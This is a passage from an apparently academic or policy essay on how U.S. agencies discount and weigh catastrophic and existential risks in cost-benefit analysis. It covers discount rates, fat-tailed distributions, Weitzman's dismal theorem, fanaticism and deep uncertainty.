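Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, a person twice as rich gains half as much from an extra dollar. The remaining term, δ (delta), covers impatience and, in the British version, the risk of a devastating event.

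The British government sets δ at 1.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, for a discount rate of 3.5%. The economist Joseph Cordes, who reviewed the draft of the 2023 American guidance for the White House, stresses that the result depends entirely on such assumptions (Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). An analyst who thought impatience had no place in public policy and ignored the risk of extinction would set δ at zero and get 2%. One who kept the British δ but set η at 2 would get 5.5%. In Livermore's example, the first analyst would put the present value at $50 million and the second at about $2.

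The Ramsey formula does not include the return on capital. In a simple model with no taxes or market failures, people save until the return on their savings equals the Ramsey rate, so discounting at either rate gives the same answer. In practice the return on capital is usually higher. Vining (2018) argues in *The Social Rate of Time Preference and the Social Discount Rate* for basing the discount rate on society's preferences between present and future consumption, and recommends 3.5% for projects within one generation and declining rates for longer ones.

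### When the harm is a collapse or an extinction

The argument from growth assumes that the victims will be rich, but a catastrophe could make them poor. Suppose that a nuclear war in 50 years leaves the survivors with a tenth of today's income. Consumption per person would have shrunk by an average of about 4.5% a year. With the other British values, the Ramsey rate is 1.5% minus 4.5%, or about −3%. At a negative rate, the survivors' losses count for more than the same losses today, because each dollar matters more to them. Applying the usual 3.5% would treat the survivors as almost three times as rich as people today.

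The Ramsey formula also works best for small changes to an economy whose growth the analyst can take as given, but preventing a collapse changes that growth. A more careful analyst would estimate people's welfare with and without the disaster and compare the two directly.

The White House budget office, OMB, accepted part of this reasoning when it revised its guidance. Many regulations are worth most when things go badly, unlike a new bridge, which is worth most when the economy is thriving and traffic is heavy. In its explanation of the revision, OMB (2023) called this benefit of regulations "insurance value" and acknowledged that it could justify a lower discount rate. Stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment seem to be clear examples. OMB did not set a lower rate for such rules because it found no accepted way to measure how a regulation's benefits rise and fall with the economy.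 It preferred that agencies adjust the dollar values, rather than the discount rate, for risk.

Even without a collapse, growth is a weaker reason to discount future lives than future money, because richer people pay more for safety. The health department already raises its value of a statistical life each year as incomes grow. If that value rises in proportion to income and η is 1, the increase offsets the decline in the value of an extra dollar as people get richer, and δ is the only reason left in the Ramsey formula to discount future deaths.

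The argument from investment depends on whether money can make up for the harm. A fund that grows for 50 years could compensate people for a flooded town, but not for human extinction. LawAI therefore recommends a discount rate of zero in a narrow set of cases involving irreversible harm. It reasons that a resource is worth more now than later only if someone can invest it to produce more, which is impossible once the resource is gone.

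A well-known objection to discounting lives at zero while money still earns interest is that the government would put off life-saving programs forever. Suppose a program costs $100 million and saves ten lives in whatever year it runs. If the government waits a year and invests the money at 5%, it can save the same ten lives and have $5 million left over. The same calculation applies every year after that. The objection is much weaker for catastrophes. The ten lives in the example can still be saved next year, but every year of delay is another year in which a preventable war or pandemic might happen.

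The possibility of extinction is a good reason to discount ordinary benefits, such as those of a bridge, because nobody may be left to receive them. Applying the same discount to a policy that makes extinction less likely would be circular. If the yearly risk is 0.2% and never changes, humanity can expect to last another 500 years on average. Permanently halving the risk raises that to 1,000 years. An analyst who fixed the risk at 0.2% in the discount rate would leave out most of the policy's benefit.

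Impatience is the only reason for discounting that a catastrophe would not weaken, and it is the hardest to defend when a policy affects different generations. People may prefer to have their own benefits sooner, but that gives them little reason to count a death in 2200 as less important than one in 2030.

### Why uncertainty lowers the rate

Nobody knows what discount rate will be right over the next several centuries. To find the expected present value of Livermore's harm, an analyst who thinks that 1% and 5% are equally likely has to average the present values at those rates, which are $6.9 billion and $25. The result is about $3.5 billion, roughly 9,000 times the $380,000 or so that comes from discounting at the average rate of 3%. A single rate of about 1.1% would also give $3.5 billion.

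| Years until the harm | Single rate equivalent to equal chances of 1% and 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 1.1% |

When the correct discount rate could be either 1% or 5%, the effective rate falls over time because the 5% case contributes less and less to the average present value. The two rates give similar present values for a benefit one year away, but for a benefit 500 years away, almost all the expected present value comes from the possibility that 1% is right.

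Uncertainty about future interest rates supports a declining discount rate only if the uncertainty persists. If the rate jumped between 1% and 5% at random every year, the high and low years would even out and the effective rate would stay near 3%. Economists who favor declining rates therefore have to argue that interest rates can stay low for generations.

In an appendix to Circular A-4, OMB (2023) modeled the discount rate as a long-run trend that drifts at random, with a shorter cycle around it. OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for the rate, none of which could fall below zero, and averaged the resulting present values. The effective rate was 2.0% until 2079 and then fell in steps to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172.

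Cordes warned that the level and shape of such a schedule are likely to be very sensitive to the assumptions behind it, and that the draft gave little justification for the schedule it proposed. The example above supports his point about sensitivity. Over 500 years, the lowest rate that an analyst considers possible can affect the result much more than the probability assigned to it. If the analyst raises the lower possible rate from 1% to 2%, the present value of the harm drops from $3.5 billion to $25 million. If the analyst keeps the 1% rate but gives it only a 1 in 10 chance, the present value is still about $690 million.

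### The federal rates

According to Cordes, OMB told agencies to use a discount rate of 10%, then lowered it to 7% in 1992. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 added a second rate of 3%. The 7% rate is an estimate of the return on capital, and the 3% rate comes from the yield on government bonds. All these rates exclude inflation. When a rule has important effects on later generations, agencies may add a calculation at a lower but positive rate.

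The Biden administration's 2023 guidance used the same basic method for the lower rate with newer data. OMB averaged the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year Treasury securities from 1993 to 2022, which was 1.7%, and added 0.3 percentage points to switch to a different measure of inflation, giving a rate of 2%. Pizer and Prest (2025) attribute the drop from 3% to the decline in market interest rates. OMB also replaced the 7% rate with an approach called the shadow price of capital. An agency using it estimates how much private investment a rule displaces, converts that into the consumption people would eventually have enjoyed, and then discounts everything at the lower rate.

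The 2003 rates apply now because the Trump administration withdrew the newer guidance in February 2025. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* requires agencies to use both 3% and 7% in cost-benefit analysis. A separate document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending programs, which would include most of Shulman and Thornley's package. In April 2025, OMB director Russell Vought restored the circular's 1992 version, which sets a default rate of 7% (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

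| Present value of a $1 trillion harm | In 10 years | In 50 years | In 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (2003 guidance, in force) | $508 billion | $34 billion | $39 million |
| 3% (2003 guidance, in force) | $744 billion | $228 billion | $12 billion |
| 2% falling to 1.1% (2023 guidance, withdrawn) | $820 billion | $372 billion | $79 billion |

For a harm 150 years away, replacing 3% with the 2023 schedule makes the present value almost seven times larger. Agencies must now use both 3% and 7%, and the present value at 3% is about 300 times the value at 7%. A measure against a distant catastrophe could therefore easily pass a cost-benefit test at 3% and fail by a wide margin at 7%. For a harm ten years away, the choice of rate matters far less, which supports Livermore's view that current methods are good enough to justify many measures against near-term risks.

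Some critics of the 2% rate wanted a higher one, while LawAI wanted lower rates. Cordes thought 2% might be too low because the Federal Reserve had deliberately held down interest rates during part of the period. He suggested 3% as the main rate, with 2% and 4% or 5% as alternatives. In response to similar comments, OMB said that bond yields in July 2023 were still slightly below their 30-year average. Some commenters wanted to add a large risk premium, and one proposed an upper limit of 20%.

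The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget on the proposed draft* rejected altogether the use of bond yields to set the discount rate. Bond yields show how investors trade their own money over time, and the institute objected that using them makes an ethical question about the future look like a scientific one. The criticism applies equally to the 3% rate now in force. It is strongest for long periods, because people who will be born in 2150 cannot trade in today's bond market.

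### People who would never exist

Discounting determines how much weight a future loss receives, but not whether the absence of future people counts as a loss. If a disaster killed everyone in 2150, its victims would include billions of people who are not yet born today. Most people would agree that those deaths matter. They disagree about whether it also matters that the disaster would prevent later generations from being born.

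Livermore argues that adding up the value of a statistical life for everyone alive at the time does not capture the harm of extinction, because extinction also removes "the possibility of all future lives". On this view, a good life has value whether or not the person already exists. Supporters point out that almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer. They argue that if the suffering in a possible life is a reason not to create it, the happiness in a possible life should also carry some weight.

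Others hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that people who never exist have no interests a government could neglect. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality requires making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. On this view, extinction would still be terrible because of the deaths and because it would destroy much of what living people care about, including their hopes for their children, but the absence of later generations would not itself add to the harm.

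Each view has implications that its supporters find awkward. Counting every additional good life might give a government reason to prefer an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller and much happier one. If only harm to particular people counts, it is hard to explain what is wrong with leaving later generations a ruined climate, because large policies change who meets whom and when they have children. Most of the people alive in 2200 would never have existed under a different policy, so as long as their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who made this problem famous, thought it showed that morality cannot depend only on harm to particular people. A defender of the narrower view can reply that governments should care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, without caring how many there are.

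The discount rate affects how much this dispute matters in practice. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, 100 million more are born each year indefinitely, and an analyst gives every future life the same value as a present one before discounting. At 7%, all future births together count as much as 1.4 billion present lives. At 3%, they count as much as 3.3 billion, still fewer than the people already alive. At 0.19%, the rate based only on the risk of catastrophe, they count as much as more than 50 billion, and the present population is a small part of the total. Posner doubled the population to allow for the unborn, which is equivalent here to a rate of about 1.25%.

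Agencies do not normally make such a calculation. They count the discounted value of future harm to people they expect to exist, but they do not credit a rule that saves a young woman's life with the value of the children she might later have. The value of a statistical life would not be a suitable measure anyway, because people who never exist cannot pay for their own safety. LawAI asked OMB to include future generations among the groups whose gains and losses agencies report separately. Separate reporting would draw attention to the costs a rule imposes on later people, but an agency would still have to decide whether to count people who are never born.

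An agency can leave the question open when a measure's benefits to people already alive justify its cost, as Shulman and Thornley argue of their proposal. It could not leave the question open for survival refuges, because almost all the benefit would go to people who would otherwise never exist.

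## Small probabilities of enormous losses

Whatever discount rate an agency uses, it also has to multiply a catastrophe's harm by its probability. The chemical plant example had one size of accident, and Shulman and Thornley used one threshold, 5 billion deaths, but real catastrophes vary in size. For some kinds of risk, the rarest and largest events account for most of the expected harm, so a cost-benefit analysis can depend on probabilities that nobody has measured.

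### Fat tails

Human height follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which extremes are very rare. The average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall, and Phillips-Robins notes that 95% of men are between 5 feet 3 and 6 feet 3. The tallest person ever recorded was 8 feet 11. Adding him to a group of 1,000 ordinary men would raise their average height by less than a twentieth of an inch.

Pandemic deaths have a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a normal distribution. They follow a power law, in which the frequency of events falls by a fixed factor each time their size grows by a fixed factor. Suppose that pandemics ten times as deadly are only five times as rare. Each larger class of pandemic then kills twice as many people in the long run as the class below it, and the worst class accounts for most of the deaths. Averaging the death tolls from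 a century without a major pandemic would therefore give far too low a figure, and a single new pandemic could multiply it.

Earthquakes, wars and stock prices also have fat tails. If earthquakes varied in size the way people do, the one that struck Japan in March 2011 would have been equivalent to a woman 20 feet tall, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*.

Thin and fat tails can be hard to tell apart over the range where data exist. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) compares two possible distributions for global warming by the end of the century, chosen so that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C.

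| Warming of at least | Probability, thin tail | Probability, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 36% | 23% |
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

At 20°C the fat-tailed probability is almost 400 times the other. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution was right.

Unlikely outcomes can matter a great deal even when they are less extreme than 20°C of warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "extremely unlikely" for outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. The economist John Quiggin estimates that such outcomes account for about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, adds that most things people insure against, such as car crashes, are also extremely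 unlikely by this definition.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails could undermine cost-benefit analysis altogether. He called his main result the "dismal theorem". The mathematics also applies to any other risk with no clear limit on the damage.

The argument starts from risk aversion. Most people would refuse to bet half their income on a coin toss, because losing would hurt them more than winning would help. Economists attribute this to marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, which is higher when people are poorer. In the Ramsey formula, η measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. If η is 2 and c is consumption as a share of today's level, marginal utility is 1/c². An extra dollar is then worth four times as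 much to someone living on half of today's consumption, 100 times as much at a tenth, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility rises without limit.

Expected marginal utility is the sum of each outcome's marginal utility multiplied by its probability. Apart from discounting for impatience, it determines how much consumption society should give up today for a small, guaranteed amount in the future. The sum is finite if, as losses grow, their probability falls fast enough to offset the rise in marginal utility.

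Weitzman argued that analysts often can't safely ignore the most extreme outcomes, because nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution. If analysts knew its spread, they could safely ignore the far tail. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, and the true spread may be wider than the data suggest. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. Under Weitzman's assumptions, no finite amount of data makes those tails thin, because disasters seldom appear in the data.

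If consumption falls by half repeatedly and η is 2, each halving multiplies marginal utility by four. Under a normal distribution, each further halving eventually becomes less than a quarter as likely as the one before, so the worst outcomes add less and less to expected marginal utility. Under a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls more and more slowly. If it falls with the tenth power of the number of halvings, for example, an outcome 101 halvings down is only about 10% less likely than one 100 halvings down. Because its marginal utility is four times as high, it adds more to the total, and the same is true of each halving after it, so expected marginal utility is infinite.

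#### A worked example

A simpler distribution shows the same problem in numbers. Let consumption c lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is today's level, and let its probability density be 1.5√c. Marginal utility is again 1/c². If the analyst ignores every outcome below a floor d, expected marginal utility is:

∫ 1.5√c × (1/c²) dc, from d to 1 = 3 × (1/√d − 1)

| Floor | Chance that consumption falls below it | Expected marginal utility above it |
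|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 27 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 1 million | 297 |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 1 billion | 2,997 |

Lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.0001 of today's consumption adds outcomes with a combined probability of just under 1 in 1,000, and these account for 270 of the 297. With no floor, the answer is infinite. Analysts could not use records of past events to choose between these floors, so an arbitrary choice largely determines the answer.

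Weitzman's model sets a floor on consumption, based on something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilization. The floor is about 0.01 if people value survival at 100 times their yearly consumption, and about 0.001 if they value it at 1,000 times. In the worked example, lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise expected marginal utility from 27 to 92.

Expected marginal utility can be infinite even when people should give up only a limited share of their consumption for safety. If marginal utility is 1/c², utility is −1/c, and its expected value in the worked example is −3. A certain consumption of one third gives the same utility, so people would give up at most two thirds of today's consumption to escape the gamble. If consumption near zero were slightly more probable, that limit would disappear. In Weitzman's model, expected marginal utility and the expected loss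 of utility are both infinite, so society should in theory sacrifice almost everything to prevent the disaster.

### When the theorem holds

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the best-known models of the costs of climate change, thought Weitzman had raised an important point but overstated its reach. He concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations.

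A fat tail alone does not make expected marginal utility infinite. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, considered distributions whose density near zero is proportional to cᵏ. Expected marginal utility is finite if k + 1 is greater than η. This condition fails in the worked example, where k is 0.5 and η is 2. If the density were 3c² instead, k + 1 would be 3 and the condition would hold. Expected marginal utility would then be 3, and lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.0001 would change it by only about 1%.

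Nordhaus also doubted that marginal utility rises without limit. If it did, he wrote, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰. Neither societies nor individuals behave this way.

Nordhaus then looked for very fat tails in economic history, using data on how far output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of cases and by more than half in 1.1%. He calculated from the shape of this distribution that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which he considered higher than the values economists normally observe.

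This evidence is weaker than it looks. Pindyck gives a usual range for η of 1.5 to 4, so Nordhaus's threshold is at the edge of that range. For declines of more than 70%, Nordhaus found a fatter tail, and his formula then gives a threshold of about 3.4, which is also within that range. The most extreme observations all came from Liberia during its economic collapse. Liberia could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, which would not be possible if the whole world collapsed.

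#### How fat the climate tail is

The two economists also disagreed about the climate evidence. Weitzman drew on 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. On average, the probability of more than about 7°C of warming was 5%. He then allowed for the methane that warming releases from permafrost and the seabed, and estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

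Nordhaus objected to averaging the upper limits of separate studies because combining independent studies ought to narrow the uncertainty. He also used ice-core records to argue that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide could not exceed about 12°C, which would cut off the tail. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that most of the studies used different models rather than repeating measurements with the same one. He added that a limit on temperature does not limit the harm, because nobody knows what 12°C of warming would do to civilization.

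Later estimates of warming are lower. Phillips-Robins cites an IPCC estimate that implies a 5% chance of more than 5°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. But the shape of the tail still matters. With a normal distribution, there is little chance of warming above about 6°C, while a fat tail could leave a more than 1% chance of warming above 10°C.

#### What a policy can change

Nordhaus's most useful point for regulators is that the dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be, but not how any policy would change it. A cost-benefit analysis compares the future with and without some measure. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, their presence in the tail would not affect the choice among measures that work only on smaller ones. Parson made a similar criticism of Posner's spending comparisons.

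Nordhaus also describes a practical test. Suppose planners are deciding how far buildings should stand from an earthquake fault, and planning for the worst earthquake in a century gives a distance of 100 meters. They can repeat the analysis for earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, the tail matters but the planners can still find a best policy. If it keeps growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best distance, and they are in the situation the theorem describes.

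#### A limit on marginal utility

Pindyck accepted that the tail might be fat but rejected infinite marginal utility. He agreed that an extra unit of consumption would be extremely valuable to people close to starvation, perhaps worth as much as a statistical life or some large multiple of it, but its value would still be finite. If marginal utility has any upper limit, its expected value is finite even when the tail is fat.

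A thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one if marginal utility stops rising once losses are large enough. In Pindyck's model, consumption falls by five sixths at 5°C of warming. If marginal utility stops rising at that point, its expected value is about 10.4 with the thin-tailed distribution in the table above and 7.9 with the fat-tailed one, because the thin-tailed distribution puts more probability on warming of 2 to 4°C. If marginal utility keeps rising until 20°C, its expected value is 13 with the thin-tailed distribution and about 21 with the fat-tailed one.

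Pindyck concluded that economists were paying too much attention to whether the tail was fat. He wrote that governments should act against a near-existential threat if it is "not totally improbable" and they can reduce it, and that they do not need a debate about utility functions to decide this. But his results depend heavily on where the analyst sets the limit.

### What Weitzman conceded

In his reply to Nordhaus, Weitzman readily agreed that nobody would really pay 100% of output to prevent a climate disaster and that any of several adjustments would make the infinite result finite. He called Nordhaus's point that several conditions must hold together "essentially correct". *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) later described infinity as "a side show". His main concern was that the finite answer still depended on obscure choices about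 how to cut off the tail.

Weitzman also accepted that a fat tail of possible temperatures has little effect unless very high temperatures do enormous damage. Nordhaus's model used a formula meant for modest warming. Weitzman extended it to 10°C and got a loss of only 19% of output. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to cutting yearly growth from 2% to 1.9%.

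Weitzman also made a very different calculation. American estimates of the value of a statistical life come to about 200 years of average income. If 10°C of warming would wipe out humanity and had a 1 in 20 chance of happening, each person should be willing to pay about ten years' income to prevent it. He said that this calculation had "many serious flaws", including that the disaster would be centuries away. He argued that the answer could be trivial or overwhelming, depending on assumptions that no one could check.

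By then the two economists agreed on much. Weitzman called cost-benefit analysis "valuable, even indispensable" and wanted economists to publish results under many different assumptions about extremes. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when to use the method. They still disagreed about the burden of proof. Weitzman compared the choice to deciding whether to fully insure a house against fire when one expert recommends it and an equally credible one calls it unnecessary. He thought most people would not decide by tossing a coin, because the two possible mistakes are so unequal. Pindyck responds to such arguments that the decision depends on the price of the insurance.

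Federal agencies' normal methods would give a finite result, because they assign each death a fixed value. At the Transportation Department's value of $14.2 million per death, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would cost about $4.7 quadrillion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of this has an expected cost of $470 billion, and a 1 in 1 million chance has an expected cost of $4.7 billion. Because the result is still very sensitive to the probability, an agency could at least report how small the probability would have to be before a measure failed a cost-benefit test.

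### Several catastrophes at once

An agency that had settled all these questions for one catastrophe could still reach the wrong answer by ignoring other catastrophes. Pindyck imagines a society that faces 12 possible catastrophes and would pay 10% of its output to avoid any one of them if it were the only threat. Paying that much for each of the 12 would take 120% of output.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows that the problem arises well before the money runs out. In one of its examples, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, so both would cut it to a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption today and 35% at the future date. With η at 2 and no discounting, welfare is minus the sum of 1/c for the two dates, where c is consumption, so a number closer to zero is better.

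| Policy | Consumption today | Future consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project costs 35% of consumption, and society would pay up to 40% to prevent either catastrophe while the other remains, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But preventing both is worse than preventing only one. After paying for the first project, society is poorer and would pay only 33% of its remaining consumption for the second, less than the 35% it costs.

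The second catastrophe also affects whether the first is worth preventing. If the first were the only threat, society would pay no more than 33% to prevent it, and the project would fail the test. The prospect of a second catastrophe makes future people poorer and their remaining consumption more valuable, which raises the figure to 40%.

With more than two catastrophes, even preventing the most serious one first can be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three, in which the benefit of preventing the first far exceeds the cost and the surplus is smaller for each of the other two. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, but the best policy overall is to prevent only the other two. Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to viruses, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The best set to prevent depended in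 complicated ways on risk aversion and patience, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?*.

These results apply to projects that are large compared with the whole economy, individually or combined. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year, a tiny share of American output, so an agency could reasonably ignore these results when assessing its parts. Deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions might be too large for that. Someone would then have to compare them with measures against other catastrophes, which an agency responsible for only one risk is badly placed to do.

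### Fanaticism

A tiny probability can also dominate an analysis when there are only two possible outcomes and no tail. Phillips-Robins imagines a policymaker who can fund one of two programs. One reduces air pollution and is very likely to save a few thousand lives. The other is research that has a very small chance of stopping terrorists from developing a weapon that could wipe out humanity. If extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives, even a 1 in 100 billion chance of averting it is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, which is more than the pollution program is expected to save.

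Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny chance of a vast gain or loss outweigh every ordinary benefit in this way. An extreme version is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises an astronomically large reward to anyone who hands over a wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make accepting look worthwhile. The policy equivalent would be to ban an activity, such as running a particle accelerator, merely because someone suggested it could destroy the world.

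#### Why it is hard to reject

Most people would dismiss the mugger, but Phillips-Robins gives an argument that makes it hard to justify doing so. A policy with a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than one that is certain to save a single life. If the chance of success is then reduced by another 0.001% of its value and the number of lives is increased enormously, the new policy seems better again, at least if the number is large enough. This step can be repeated indefinitely.

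After 100,000 steps the chance of success is about 37%. After a million it is about 1 in 22,000, and more steps can make it as low as anyone wants. If each policy is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that at some point a minute reduction in the probability outweighs any increase in the number of lives, and any particular point is difficult to defend.

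The argument works only if the number of lives at stake can far exceed the world's population. If an agency counts only people now alive, the benefit stops growing once a policy would save everyone, and lowering the probability further makes the policy worse. At the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life, a $1 billion measure would need at least a 1 in 4.7 million chance of saving every American to pay for itself. Fanaticism is therefore much more of a problem for a government that counts all future generations, an approach Shulman and Thornley advise against. Their own package does not rely on such small probabilities, since they assume it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe within ten years.

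Even so, 1 in 4.7 million is smaller than any probability experts could estimate with confidence. Someone who wanted to justify a $1 billion program could easily propose a slightly higher probability.

#### Discounting extravagant claims

Phillips-Robins's main reply comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which people start with an expectation based on past experience and revise it as evidence arrives, making smaller revisions when the evidence is less reliable. Claims of enormous benefits usually rest on very uncertain estimates, so they should change an analyst's mind very little.

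Suppose that similar programs have saved an average of 10 lives per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 10, and a new study estimates that a program would save 30, with a standard error of 30. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate rises from 10 lives to 12. If the study had instead estimated 1,000 lives, with a standard error of 1,000, the best estimate would be only 10.1, so the program would look worse than it did with the smaller estimate. Phillips-Robins writes that a claim that a policy can save billions of lives suggests that "something has gone wrong in the evaluation process".

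This answers the mugger, but it is less reliable for real catastrophes. The calculation assumes that the effects of past programs follow a normal distribution, which makes very large effects almost impossible from the start. If the benefits of programs have a fat tail, as pandemic deaths do, an extreme claim deserves more weight. The result also depends on which past programs are used. Ordinary health and safety programs could never have saved a billion lives, so their record is of little use in judging a program designed to prevent a nuclear war.

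#### A case in words

When an analysis depends on a low probability of an enormous cost or benefit, Phillips-Robins therefore wants the agency to add a plausible qualitative case for the policy. He accepts that some long shots are worth taking, but he thinks a policymaker should always be able to support one with "a more intuitive argument".

For the bioweapon research, such a case might explain how terrorists could obtain the weapon, which step the research would block, and why other safeguards would fail. A reader could then dispute each claim separately, which is impossible with a bare figure of 1 in 100 billion. The requirement would also reveal proposals whose only support is the size of the disaster they aim to prevent.

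Intuition also has weaknesses. Phillips-Robins himself cites psychologists who find that people tend to ignore small probabilities and events they have never experienced. Before Covid-19, an official could have used the influenza of 1918 to make a persuasive case for pandemic measures. It would be harder to make one for an equally probable danger with no precedent.

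## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

An expected value calculation needs a probability for every outcome, and for some catastrophes nobody has a credible one. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty. Some scholars deny that it is a real obstacle to cost-benefit analysis. Others have proposed rules for choosing a policy without probabilities. The best known rule is to avoid the worst case.

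### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. An insurance company that covers thousands of similar houses can measure the risk of fire from its past claims. In *The General Theory of Employment*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) wrote "We simply do not know" about uncertain matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, and the obsolescence of a new invention.

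The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who headed OIRA in Barack Obama's first term, points out that uncertainty comes in degrees. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls uncertainty "bounded" when an analyst can say, for example, that a probability is between 10% and 20% but cannot narrow it further. An analyst who can say only that it is between 1% and 99% knows almost nothing. People may also be ignorant of what could go wrong.

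Climate change is a common example of deep uncertainty. Scientists have to predict emissions, then the warming those emissions will cause, then the effect of that warming on economies and health. Phillips-Robins notes that each step adds uncertainty. The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022) writes in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that the IPCC uses the term "deep uncertainty" for the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet if warming exceeds 3°C.

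Circular A-4 tells agencies in this position to present several plausible scenarios and to consider doing more research before they regulate. Farber complains that it does not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. Agencies sometimes leave the danger out, which has the same effect on the analysis as setting its probability at zero. Farber (2011), in *Uncertainty*, criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for refusing to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk.

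### Whether every choice implies a probability

Phillips-Robins considers deep uncertainty "an incoherent concept in practical policymaking". He follows the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that economists can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability. A commuter who takes the New York subway is acting as if the chance of a terrorist attack on it that day were tiny, even if she says that nobody can put a number on that chance.

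A more formal version of the argument uses bets. Suppose a man would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if a war starts this year, and also $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if no war starts. A bookmaker who sells him both tickets collects $120 and pays out $100, whether or not a war starts. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. To avoid a certain loss, the man must keep the sum of his two prices to no more than $100, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

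The argument assumes that a rational person will always take one side of any bet, but many people would prefer not to bet at all. The bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from a woman who would buy either ticket only for $20 or less and sell either only for $80 or more, and her prices do not imply one specific probability. Phillips-Robins replies that officials cannot decline to bet, because doing nothing is also a choice. An official who rejects a $1 billion measure that would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster is acting as if the disaster had less than a 1% chance of happening.

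Critics answer that a probability obtained this way may be worthless. The social theorist Jon Elster observed that a political scientist could be pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on the answer. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule say that such probabilities lack "any credible epistemic warrant", meaning any good reason to believe them. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think people can discuss catastrophic pandemics or nuclear annihilation only through stories. Sunstein mentions that his two Labradors' reactions to cars and strangers also imply probabilities, though nobody would use those probabilities to assess traffic safety.

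A well-known experiment also suggests that people do not treat unknown odds as ordinary probabilities. One urn contains equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color they are betting on. If they thought the second urn was less than half red, they should prefer it when betting on blue. Farber accepts that this preference may be irrational in a laboratory but considers it more reasonable elsewhere. When two scientific models give completely different answers, the true answer may be one that neither predicts, as if the second urn also contained green balls.

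Phillips-Robins accepts that people reason badly about probabilities, but he argues that the same biases affect precautionary rules of thumb, so officials should try to make better estimates. His argument about bets does not provide those estimates. The official who rejected the $1 billion measure can work out that she treated the chance of disaster as less than 1%, but not whether the chance was actually that low.

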